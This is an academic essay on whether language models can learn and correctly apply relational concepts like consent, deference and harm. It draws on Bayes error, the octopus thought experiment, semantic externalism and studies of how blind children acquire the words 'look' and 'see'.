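# Whether AI systems can learn the meaning of relational terms such as deference, consent and harm

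## Relational terms and what a learning system can observe

Relational terms such as "consent", "deference" and "harm" describe relations between two or more parties. For example, a description of a surgeon alone cannot establish whether a patient has consented to an operation. These terms matter for artificial intelligence because developers want AI systems to avoid harming people, respect what people have agreed to, and leave certain decisions to the people in charge. Many of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large collections of text and produce text in reply. The words "consent" and "harm" appear constantly in the text these models process, but the models have much less access to the facts that determine whether the words apply in a given case. Those facts often involve what is in another person's mind or events that never took place. Whether such a system can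 learn what relational terms mean and apply them correctly is an open question.

*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) describes a software agent that posts photographs for its user, Alice, including some that show her friends. Alice is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it should follow. Her friends are third parties, people whom the agent's conduct affects but who neither instruct it nor rate its work. Singh argues that the agent should make sure the friends also agree to the posting, but the agent cannot tell from Alice's instruction whether they do.

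### The places in a relation

Logicians classify predicates by how many things they apply to. "x is asleep" has one place, "x is adjacent to y" has two, and "x is between y and z" has three. Order can matter too, since Ann may love Bob without Bob loving Ann. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) distinguishes a relation from a relational property, which results from filling one of the relation's places. For example, filling one place in the marriage relation with Cleopatra gives the property of being married to Cleopatra, which belongs to Antony alone, though he has it only because of a fact that includes her.

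Everyday adjectives also describe relations without naming everything involved. Whether a chatbot's answer is "harmless" depends on who might be harmed and what the answer is compared with. The person who applies the label assumes both without stating them, so harmlessness looks like a property of the answer alone, as its length is.

Consent is a relation between at least three things: x consents to y doing z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* adds that x consents to the act under a certain description. A man who agrees to a physician's touch as part of a cancer examination has not thereby agreed to the same touch for another purpose. Medical consent also requires that x has the capacity to decide, understands what y has disclosed and chooses voluntarily. y has to infer these facts about x.

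Philosophers disagree about how much of consent is visible. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that consent is the mental state of waiving one's objection to an act, and that a signature or a spoken "yes" is only evidence of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical practice seems to require some outward expression as well, which may be as slight as not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe. On either view, the outward sign alone is not enough for an observer to establish consent. Many people who enrol in placebo-controlled trials fail to appreciate that they might not receive the treatment under study, and their signatures look no different from those of people who do appreciate it. Even the deliberately minimal account in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires the consenter to know that she is giving consent, how to exercise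 her right to give or refuse it, and what the request is for.

Singh lists nine criteria for consent, and only one of them, visibility, is an observable communication. A second is that y has not misled x, which y can check against its own conduct. Most of the others concern whether x is free of coercion, mentally fit, attentive, correctly informed, and old enough under the law. Some philosophers hold that consent can be valid despite poor comprehension if the person had a fair opportunity to understand. The party giving the explanation can observe whether it was fair, but still cannot observe whether the person is free from pressure.

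Deference also has three places: x defers to y about z. In *Deferring*, a review of a book by Philip Soper, the legal theorist Schauer (2005) distinguishes deferring from being persuaded, because someone who defers may act on another party's decision while still thinking it wrong. Deference does not require that y outrank x, since appellate courts defer to trial courts and teachers sometimes defer to students. When x is an AI system and y is its principal, the relevant fact about y is what the principal has decided. The system usually learns of that decision from a message, which can be forged, ambiguous or out of date. Schauer adds that if Alice expects Zeke to defer to her, she may announce what she thinks Zeke would prefer, to spare him from acting on a decision he thinks mistaken. Her announcement then does not show what she herself thinks best.

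Deference also depends on x's reason for acting. When x and y agree, x's conduct is the same whether x acted because the decision was y's or because x had independently reached the same conclusion.

Many philosophers think "x harms y" is incomplete and should read "x harms y compared with baseline b." On a standard formulation, given by Carlson (2018), an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been on balance better off had no one performed it. Judging whether y was harmed therefore requires knowing how well y's life goes and how well it would have gone otherwise. In a case discussed in Northcott's *Harm and Causation* (2015), someone stops a surgeon from operating to cure your blindness. That person has harmed you because you would otherwise have been able to see, even though a record of your condition shows no change. Northcott also argues that one event can harm a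 person relative to one alternative and not another, and that the answer is objective once the alternative is fixed. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* describes and partly adopts a non-comparative account, on which being badly off is enough for suffering a harm. That account needs no baseline, but applying it still requires knowing how well off y is.

### What a language model learns from

A language model's training draws on text that other people wrote, on the model's own inputs and outputs, and on people's ratings of those outputs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how developers use these. In pretraining, the model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a very large body of text and predicts the next one. After "The cat is on the", a good prediction is "mat". At first the predictions are no better than chance.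 After each prediction, the training procedure compares it with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the difference. Billions of these steps produce a model that writes fluently but has no built-in preference for truthful or inoffensive text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes afterwards and has three stages. First, people rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt, often by how helpful, harmless and honest they seem. Developers then use the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to score responses. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed, but the model can still adapt its answers to the current prompt.

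All of this lies on the system's side of the interaction. The system receives a user's typed words, but not what the user understood when typing them or what happened to the user afterward. Ratings record a rater's judgement, and the rater may have seen no more of the affected person than the system did. The body of text is the richest of these sources for relational terms. It contains court judgments about forged signatures, patients' accounts of operations they never understood, and novels in which one character gives way to another while privately disagreeing. Such writing describes the hidden side of the relation, as people knew or imagined it, but it cannot contain the hidden side of the case now in front of the system. Whether a word learned from such text refers to anything outside the text is a separate dispute.

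### Identical records

Suppose an assistant program at a clinic has to judge, from each patient's record, whether the patient has consented to a procedure. The record holds a description of the procedure and a typed "yes". In 90% of cases, the patient read the description, understood it and agreed. In the other 10%, a relative typed the "yes" without asking the patient, but the record looks exactly the same.

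Suppose that for training the assistant gets a large number of these records, each with a correct label that says whether the patient had consented. It can do no better than a fixed policy, because nothing in the input separates one record from the next. Let q be the probability with which it answers "consented". It is right when it gives that answer to a genuine case, and also when it gives the opposite answer to a false one, so its expected accuracy is

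0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

Accuracy is highest when q = 1, where it equals 0.9, so the best policy is to answer "consented" every time and be wrong about one patient in ten. An assistant that answered "consented" 90% of the time, to match the true proportion, would be right only 82% of the time.

More labelled data would help the assistant estimate how often a "yes" is genuine, but not whether a particular "yes" is genuine. With 100 labelled records, the estimated share of genuine cases has a standard error of 3 percentage points. With a million, the standard error falls to 0.03 points.

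The remaining 10% is the Bayes error, which *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) defines as the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve on a given problem. It equals 1 minus the probability of the most likely answer, averaged over all inputs (*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation*, 2025). Here every input is the same, so the error is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. It remains even for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's ignorance, and more examples can reduce it.

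Researchers disagree about what to call "irreducible" error. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, some count all the error that remains within a chosen type of model, while others object that a more flexible model might remove part of it. The clinic's problem is the same under both definitions, because no model, however flexible, can give reliably different answers to identical inputs.

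It is just as easy to find two cases that share the same record but differ in whether someone was harmed. A note that a patient was blind in March and blind in June fits both the case where nobody could have helped and the case where someone turned the surgeon away.

### What the ceiling does not prove

The limit on the assistant's accuracy comes from the records and applies to anyone who has only those records to go on, so it doesn't show that the assistant lacks the concept of consent. A human receptionist given the same records would also reach 90% at best, because she cannot see which ones are false. Yet she clearly has the concept, since she can explain what is missing when a relative types the "yes", and she would change her verdict if the patient rang to complain.

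The comparison does not show that the assistant has the concept either. The receptionist has agreed to things, refused them and had her refusals ignored, and she did not learn about consent from the clinic's files. A sceptic can say that her experiences gave her the concept and that a program trained on text has had nothing like them. The identical-records argument does not settle that dispute, so anyone who wants to show that text is too poor a source for the concept needs a different argument.

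The ceiling also depends on what the record contains, and that can be changed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show how two classes that overlap when a learner measures one feature can separate completely when it also measures a second. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classification, states that adding samples does not change aleatoric uncertainty, while adding useful features to each sample reduces it on average.

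An assistant that is allowed to ask questions can obtain such a feature itself. Suppose it sends a code to the patient's own phone and asks for the code back, and that 95% of genuine patients return it but only 20% of the relatives do. Of 1,000 cases, 875 now come with a correct code, and 855 of these are genuine. Of the 125 that come without one, 80 are false. If the assistant treats a case as genuine only when it receives the correct code, it judges 93.5% of cases correctly. But among the 125 cases without a code, 64% are false and 36% are genuine, so the assistant is less certain about those cases than it was before it asked. *JUCAL* also notes that a new feature can raise uncertainty for a subgroup while lowering it overall.

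The assistant has to ask a question that would get different answers in the two kinds of case. If it only asks "Are you sure?", the relative types "yes" again and the ceiling stays at 90%. Singh names dialogue through which an agent elicits valid consent as a research aim, and adds that it must be explicit without becoming tedious.

### Having, applying and being governed by a concept

The clinic example raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a system has the concept of consent, meaning that it can think or speak of consent at all. The second is whether it can apply the concept by judging correctly whether consent is present in a particular case. The third is whether the concept governs what the system does.

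Someone can have the concept and still misapply it for lack of evidence, as the receptionist does. A system can also score well without having the concept. A one-line program that prints "consented" for every record reaches the 90% ceiling, and it has no concepts at all. Millière and Buckner discuss a more elaborate case, which the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, of a machine that converses perfectly by looking up prepared answers. Most philosophers would not call that machine intelligent. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that a system has a concept unless one also knows something about how it produces them. Millière and Buckner also warn against concluding that a model cannot have some capacity because it "only predicts the next token". That is like saying that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. One has to investigate what the trained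 system does internally.

Whether an assistant's concept of consent governs its actions is a separate question, because two assistants can agree on every probability and act differently. Suppose that proceeding without consent is twenty times as bad as the delay from a check that would settle whether the patient consented. If the delay counts as a loss of 1 and there is a 0.1 probability that the patient has not consented despite the typed "yes", proceeding has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, against 1 for checking. An assistant that gave consent this weight would delay the operation and check, even though "consented" is its best guess for every record. Another assistant might make the same guess, describe consent correctly when asked, and book the operation anyway. Distinguishing them requires changing whether the patient has consented, or how likely that is on the evidence, while keeping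 everything else the same, and seeing whether the booking changes.

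## The octopus thought experiment and whether words learned from text refer

The best-known argument that text alone cannot teach meaning is a thought experiment about an octopus. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published it in 2020 in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on paper or the bytes of a file, and "meaning" for the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

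### The coconut and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus finds the cable and listens in. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Eventually it can predict how B will answer almost any message from A. It has also noticed that some words occur in similar contexts and guesses that they are partly interchangeable.

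One day the octopus cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, since A mostly wants company and the octopus can produce the kind of thing B used to write. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building it and asks how it worked. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it cannot build the catapult. But B used to answer such messages with praise, so the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this as a real answer, but according to Bender and Koller, only because she supplies the meaning herself.

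Finally, a bear chases A, who has picked up some sticks and asks B how to turn them into a weapon. She needs advice that works on actual sticks and an actual bear, and the octopus cannot give it.

The story's prediction about behaviour is out of date. A chatbot today gives usable advice about bears, because its training text, unlike the octopus's, includes what thousands of people have written about them. But the claim about meaning does not depend on that prediction. Someone who accepts the claim can say that the chatbot has more forms to draw on but still has no idea what a bear is. Researchers remain divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing specialists surveyed by Michael and colleagues in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

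### What the octopus learns about A and B

The coconut example suits the sceptic's purpose because the octopus receives only descriptions of coconuts over the cable. Some relations between people take place at least partly in the messages themselves, so in this respect the octopus is better placed to learn about consent than about coconuts. Suppose A asks whether she may read a diary that B left on her island. B says yes but changes his mind a week later, and A promises to stop. The octopus has never seen a diary, but it has received the actual request, permission and withdrawal. From many such exchanges it could learn that A reports going ahead after a "yes", that she apologises if she went ahead without one, and that B can take a "yes" back.

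The octopus still misses much of the relation. If consent is a mental state, as Alexander holds, the octopus has only received evidence of it. Even if consent also requires an outward sign, the octopus cannot tell whether B remembered what was in the diary, or whether he agreed because he feared losing A's company. It learns that A has harmed B only if one of them mentions the harm.

The octopus also stops hearing B when it cuts the cable, so it has only A's messages and its own replies. Suppose A now asks to read a second diary. The octopus correctly predicts that B would say yes, and sends "yes". A receives the message that B would have sent, but B has not agreed to anything. The octopus has done what the relative did in the clinic example. Even an accurate prediction that B would consent cannot take the place of B's consent.

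Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, apply the octopus argument to institutions. A judge's "I sentence you to ten years" has force because of who says it, with what authority and to whom. Ceresa and Ceresa accept that institutions consist partly of language, since statutes and oaths are texts. But they argue that training on next-token prediction treats a court ruling and a forum post about sentencing alike, and so loses what makes the ruling binding. This claim is too strong, because rulings and forum posts differ in the text around them, including who appeals and what the prison does next, and a model that ignored those differences would predict worse. However, the text of a judge's sentence cannot establish whether the person now speaking holds the office of judge.

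Ceresa and Ceresa also ran an experiment on three models from 2023 and 2024. They gave each model 100 everyday situations twice, asking it to respond once as, for example, a "communal" person and once as an "independent" one. They used the differences in the model's internal activity to find a direction from "independent" to "communal". They then measured where the model's activity fell along that direction in 35 new situations that used neither word, with 0 for the independent end and 1 for the communal end. The scores for the three models were −0.047, 0.008 and −0.039. A comparable score for honesty was 0.707 in the first model and 0.905 in the last. They conclude that alignment training has built honesty into the models but not institutional roles.

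The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the models represent the distinction but tend towards independence when nothing in the prompt points the other way. The directions separated the paired prompts in all 20 held-out cases. "Communal" is also a poor stand-in for a role such as judge or guardian. Ceresa and Ceresa acknowledge that they measured internal representations, not behaviour, and that other models or word choices might give different results.

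### Words with a history

The main philosophical reply to Bender and Koller comes from semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, introduce it by comparing two copies of one sentence. Ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke texts the same words to someone. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

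Luke's message is about Peano even though Luke knows almost nothing about him. He has read only one sentence containing the name, which was false, and his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke would be talking about Gödel. Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that people first attach a name to someone, perhaps at a baptism, and others then pass it on. On this account, Luke refers to Peano because he got the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano.

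Hilary Putnam made similar arguments about words for natural kinds. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word on Earth referred to H₂O and the word on Twin Earth to XYZ, because those were the liquids people on each planet had encountered and named. Putnam also pointed out that many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they rely on experts who can tell the difference. This reliance on other people's usage to settle what a word means is called semantic deference, which is different from deference in the sense of obedience.

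Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. A model's training text consists of words that people have used to refer to things, and those words have histories of use. If Luke can refer to Peano after reading one sentence, lack of contact with Peano cannot be what stops a model from doing so. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. For them, the open question is whether a model belongs to a linguistic community as Luke does, and they are not convinced by any of the obvious reasons for excluding it.

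Bender and Koller ask whether a system can learn the relation between words and the world. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the system's words stand in that relation, and the words might do so even if the system has no grasp of it. Their reply is therefore partly compatible with the octopus argument. Reference without that grasp may be enough for a name, but with "consent", people usually want to know more than whether the word refers to the right thing.

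### Burge's patient

Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) contains an example that fits relational terms better. A man who has had arthritis for years knows that it makes joints stiff, that his father had it and that it is less serious than cancer. He tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts that he was wrong.

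Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and inner experiences, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. There, his complaint to the doctor would have been true. Only the community differs between the two cases, so the difference in what he means must come from the community. In the actual case he meant arthritis, which is why the doctor could correct him. If he had meant some private ailment that can occur in thighs, the doctor would have had nothing to correct.

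The same holds for someone who believes that a contract must be in writing. When this person denies that a spoken agreement is a contract, the denial is about contracts, and it is false. A contract is a relation between parties, and chemical composition doesn't determine what counts as one. Burge held that the argument works for many sorts of words, including action verbs and abstract nouns, so it may also apply to "consent", "defer" and "harm".

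He also argued that a speaker has to understand a word to some extent before others will hold him to its public meaning. If someone uses "orangutan" for a fruit drink, nobody concludes that he believes he is drinking an ape. Language models easily meet this requirement for "consent". They can explain that consent has to be voluntary, that people can withdraw it, and that agreeing to one procedure is not agreeing to another.

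It is less clear that language models defer as the patient does. The patient gives up his view because a doctor is an authority on what "arthritis" means. A chatbot may correct itself when a user points out that spoken contracts can bind, but it may also give way to a user who confidently tells it something false. Semantic deference requires following the community's usage, and the most recent user may be a poor guide to that usage.

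### Koch's extension to social kinds, and Green's objections

Kripke required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it as the person he heard it from did. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, and so no intentions, but argues that their words can still refer. He says Kripke's condition is meant to secure continuity between earlier and later uses of a name, which people do by intending to follow earlier use. Training secures the same continuity for a model by teaching it to use words as its training texts do. After that, a word keeps its reference unless its user forms an intention to use it differently, which a system without intentions cannot do.

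Koch extends the argument from names, which are the easy case, to natural kinds and then to "paradigm terms", an idea he takes from the philosopher Christian Nimtz. A paradigm term applies to whatever is of the same kind as certain actual samples. "Water", for instance, applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples. Koch also draws on Sally Haslanger, who argues that this can work for social categories as long as the samples belong to a relatively objective type. His examples include "money" and "point guard", a position in basketball.

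"Consent" fits this pattern only in part. People do teach the word with sample cases, such as a patient who signs a form after a careful explanation. But the patient in a typical case both waives her objection inwardly and expresses agreement outwardly, so the case doesn't show which of these is consent. Alexander and his opponents could accept all the same samples and still disagree about a patient who agreed silently. "Harm" has the same difficulty, because in most clear cases the victim is both badly off and worse off than she would otherwise have been. If people's use of these words is unsettled in such cases, a model that learns from it picks up the uncertainty along with the reference, but the uncertainty doesn't imply that the model's words refer to nothing.

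Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees with Koch's conclusion but not with his argument for it. He doubts that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. A person who calls a beach ball red may be looking at it, and a person who apologises may regret something, but Koch himself does not credit models with the abilities these acts require. Green also thinks Koch requires too little of human speakers. If someone used Obama's name several times and then said she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would doubt that she had been talking about him. The causal theory also does little to explain words such as "all", "not" and "must", which nobody introduced by pointing at a sample.

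Green's own argument starts from J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a certain language, with sensitivity to its grammar. Someone who knows a little Swahili grammar but not the vocabulary can utter "Mbwa anabweka" in this way. The sentence means that the dog barks, whether or not the speaker knows that. Dust that settled into the same letters would mean nothing, because grammar played no part in arranging it. Language models are plainly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words carry their ordinary meanings. The argument applies to "consents to" as well as to "Obama", whether or not consent is a relatively objective type. But Austin's definition requires that the speaker utter the words *as* belonging to a vocabulary, and a sceptic can deny that any system without intentions does this.

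### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend this kind of scepticism in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions. They claim that language models have no such intentions, and conclude that what the models produce has no meaning.

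Their case for the role of intentions begins with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, even though there is a true reading that her listeners would find more natural. Her intention seems to determine what she said. Intentions also determine what a speaker means but leaves unstated. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130 cm five-year-old if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

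"Harm" resembles "tall" in this respect, since on a comparative account a statement about harm needs a baseline. A model may produce "The delay harmed her" when nothing settles whether the comparison is with timely treatment or with no treatment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow an exception for sentences that get their interpretation from the user's prompt, and this exception is broad. For example, a user who asks whether a patient is worse off than she would have been with timely treatment has already chosen the baseline. Green similarly suggests that, for many purposes, readers of a model's output can supply whatever the context has to settle.

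These intentions need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita has two concepts for "bat" and that one of them led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have nothing comparable, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever bat the text is about. That is true only at the model's input. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that a transformer, the usual design for language models, repeatedly updates the representation of each word based on the surrounding words. "Paris" therefore comes to have different internal states in a sentence about the Louvre and in one about Paris, Texas. This weakens that reason, but it doesn't address another reason Hattiangadi and Schoubye give, which is that the same kind of network can learn from protein sequences, and they see nothing in its vectors to indicate that it is dealing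 with language.

Rhee proposes that models may have a derivative form of reference that differs in kind from a human speaker's. On this view, a word's reference rests on a "profile", meaning the ways people identify a thing, tell it apart from others, draw conclusions about it and correct mistakes. People build profiles partly from perception and memory, while a model can only inherit the traces that profiles leave in text. To refer to consent in this sense, a model would have to distinguish consent to surgery from the consent of the governed and correct itself when it confused them. Success would show that the model had absorbed how people use the word, but an opponent could still deny that this amounts to reference.

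The externalist replies focus on the intention to defer. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that this intention must be very slight, since most speakers could not report having it. They see no clear argument that models lack it. Koch holds that no intention is needed, because training already rules out cases like the aardvark. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a causal connection to earlier uses is not enough for reference, since most effects do not represent their causes.

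Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare language models to photocopiers, which produce meaningful copies without having intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves the meaning of its original, but that models are not sensitive to meaning. If people had spoken English*, a language with the same sentences as English in the same patterns but with quite different meanings, a model trained on it would have the same parameters and give the same outputs as one trained on English.

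That much seems right, but it is also true of the people in Putnam's example. If XYZ had replaced H₂O throughout their history, nothing in their heads would be different, yet their word would refer to XYZ. So if such insensitivity ruled out reference for models, it would rule it out for these people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the people, unlike the model, at least intend to speak as their neighbours do. The disagreement is then about whether reference requires that intention or whether something else can play the same role. Koch has a plausible account of what plays that role for words used in their ordinary sense, but it helps less with a sentence about harm when neither the prompt nor the context supplies a baseline.

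If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, people treat models' outputs as meaningful by pretending that a competent speaker produced them, as they might with the ants' trail. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that this pretence is often useful and can lead to knowledge. In the clinic, the assistant's "consented" would then be neither true nor false, but the staff would act on it anyway. One could still check how often the assistant prints the word when the patient has in fact agreed.

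### Inferential role, responses and structure

Other theories explain meaning without a causal chain, and they have different implications for "consent".

On an inferential-role account, a word's meaning lies largely in the inferences that lead to it and follow from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use this account to defend language models. Words like "justice" and "prime number" have no direct link to perception for humans either, and text is a good source for the relations among concepts that give these words their meaning. "Consent" suits this treatment well. From text, a model can learn that people infer someone consented when she understood the proposal, was free to refuse and agreed. It can also learn that a surgeon who cuts without a patient's consent wrongs her, that her consent removes that wrong, and that consent obtained by threats does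 not.

On this account, a model that reliably drew these inferences would have the concept or something close to it. To apply the concept in the clinic, the model would still need to know whether the patient herself had agreed. Some versions of the account, such as Gilbert Harman's, also count the links from perception to thought and from thought to action as part of a word's role. On those versions, a system that recited the rules of consent but ignored them when booking operations would have an incomplete concept, so having the concept would partly depend on acting on it.

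Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an inference pattern alone does not determine what a word means. The rules for "and" let one infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer either one from "A and B". An electronic AND-gate follows the same pattern, since its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, but the 1s might stand for truth, high voltage or a lit lamp. The pattern does not make the word mean "and" unless the sentences it joins already mean something.

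On response-dependent accounts, which Mark Johnston named in 1989, a thing falls under a concept, roughly, if and only if people of kind S would respond to it in way R under conditions C. "Funny" is a natural example. A patient whom nobody asked has not consented, even if she would gladly have agreed, so a crude account on which she consents if she would not object once she knew the facts cannot be right. The octopus makes the same mistake when it treats B's predicted "yes" as his permission.

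A better version would use people's responses to set the standard for consent. An agreement would count as consent if reasonable, informed people would hold that it left the patient with no complaint about the act itself. Text contains many such responses, in verdicts, letters and arguments, and some writers hold that human ratings of a model's answers supply grounding in much the same way. But responses count only if the people giving them are reasonable and informed, and a rater who reads only the clinic's record is not informed enough.

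A purely structural account holds that a system's internal states have meaning because the pattern of relations among them matches a pattern in the world, without any link between words and particular things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute a view of this kind to Søgaard (2022), who observes that the vectors of language models form nearly the same pattern across different languages and across perceptual and physical spaces.

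The mathematician Max Newman raised the classic objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. Take three people, Ann, Ben and Cara. Ann has consented to Ben's publishing her photograph, Ben has consented to Cara's publishing his, and there is no other consent among them. Cara also owes money to Ann, Ann owes money to Ben, and there are no other debts. As lists of ordered pairs, the two relations are

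consents to: (Ann, Ben), (Ben, Cara)

owes money to: (Cara, Ann), (Ann, Ben).

Replacing Ann with Cara, Ben with Ann and Cara with Ben turns the first list into the second. Both relations link one person to a second and the second to a third, with no other links. A description that gives only this pattern fits both debt and consent.

Newman's point holds even without a rival relation as familiar as debt. Three people form nine ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible lists of pairs. Six of these lists have this pattern, one for each way of ordering the three people. Any other three objects, such as teacups, would also give six. So someone who learns that some relation among three things has this structure learns nothing about them except how many there are.

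A larger vocabulary rules out some rival interpretations, since text links consent to complaints and withdrawals in ways that it does not link debt. But artificial rivals remain, because one can always reassign all the words at once and preserve every connection among them. One answer, given by David Lewis, is that words refer to natural relations in preference to artificial ones. Another is to fix what some of the words refer to. If the names already refer to Ann, Ben and Cara through their histories, only one of the six lists fits. Even then, if Ann trusts Ben, Ben trusts Cara and there is no other trust among them, trust has the same list as consent. Distinguishing the two takes further cases, including hypothetical ones in which Ann trusts Ben but refuses him permission.

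### Referring to consent and misapplying the word

If the externalists are right, a language model's "consent" can refer to consent even though the model has never consented to anything or asked anyone else to. But inheriting a word's reference is easy, so it gives little assurance that a system will use the word correctly. Burge's patient, for example, referred to arthritis in the same sentence in which he was wrong about it.

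A system can misunderstand consent or misjudge a particular case, and these mistakes need different remedies. It may misunderstand what consent requires, for example by treating silence as agreement wherever a form provides for it. This resembles the patient's mistake about his thigh, and better texts or a correction from someone who knows the law may fix it. Or the system may understand what consent requires but be wrong about the case. A patient who knows that arthritis affects only joints can still be unable to tell whether his sore knee is arthritic until someone examines it. Similarly, when a relative has typed the "yes", more information about the meaning of "consent" won't help the clinic's assistant.

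Externalism also affects how to describe a system that consistently misuses "consent". Suppose a clinic trains an assistant to print "consented" whenever someone has ticked a box. If the assistant otherwise uses "consent" as other people do, Burge's reasoning favours holding it to the public meaning, so that some of its reports are false. One could instead hold that the word now means "box ticked" in this system and that all its reports are true. Koch allows that developers could train a system to depart from ordinary usage, and that its words might then not keep their ordinary reference. Either way, the staff will read "consented" in the ordinary sense, and a surgeon who relies on the report may operate on someone who never agreed.

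## What blind learners know about "look" and "see"

People blind from birth use the words "look" and "see", although they have never seen anything. Seeing is a relation between a person and what she sees, and a blind child takes part in it only by being seen. Her position is the closest human parallel to that of an AI system that must learn about consent or harm from one side of an interaction.

*There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) recounts that British empiricist philosophers such as Locke and Hume expected blind and sighted people to have very different concepts. Some early educational psychologists called blind people's visual words "verbalisms" because they thought the words meant nothing to the people using them. Sceptics now make a similar complaint about language models.

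### A blind child's "look"

The psychologists Landau and Gleitman followed three blind children from the age of about 18 months to five years. After a mild initial delay, the children's speech developed normally. Landau and Gleitman summarised the research in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child* (1984) and published it in full a year later in the book *Language and Experience*. Campbell, Righter and colleagues note in *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children* (2025) that some blind children have substantial delays, though blind adults are fluent.

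Landau and Gleitman studied what "look" meant to a blind three-year-old by giving her simple instructions and comparing her responses with those of four blindfolded sighted children of the same age. When told to touch a table, all the children tapped or banged it. When told to look at it, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it. They did this even when told to look with their hands, while also moving their hands pointlessly, such as by pressing their palms together. When told to look at the table, the blind girl kept her head still and ran her hands all over it. When told to touch it but not look at it, she banged it, and when she was then told she could look, she explored all its surfaces.

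Landau and Gleitman concluded that "look" meant the same to all the children: to explore something with the sense the child mainly uses to learn about objects. Murphy (1987), in *A blind child's meaning for look*, repeated the experiments with a totally blind three-year-old boy, who also used his hands when told to look.

The girl did not assume that other people look with their hands. When asked to let her mother touch something, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. When her mother asked to see the back of her trousers, she turned her back to her mother, whichever way she had been facing. When told to keep her mother from seeing an object, she put her body between the object and her mother. Bedny and colleagues add that Kelly, a blind four-year-old in this research, understood that sighted people could perceive colours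 and that she could not.

So the girl partly understood a relation she could not take part in herself. She could often apply the word correctly to her mother because seeing depends partly on things a blind person can check, such as which way an object faces and whether something is in the way. She could not check in the same way whether her mother's eyes were open. The clinic's assistant can likewise check some of the conditions for consent but not others.

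### Learning verbs from sentences

Landau and Gleitman also wanted to know how the girl had learned these words. They examined 15 hours of video of her mother talking to her, recorded before she used "look" and "see" freely. They first guessed that the mother said these words when an object was in the girl's hand or within reach. She did, but she also used almost every other common verb then. Whether an object was nearby distinguished "look" from "get" and "come", but not from "play" or "put".

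The common verbs also differed in grammar. Only "look" and "see" came with a clause, as in "Let's see if Granny's home". "Give" and "put" appeared with both an object and a destination, as in "She gave the book to Mary". Together, these sentence frames and the nearness of objects were enough to distinguish each common verb from the others.

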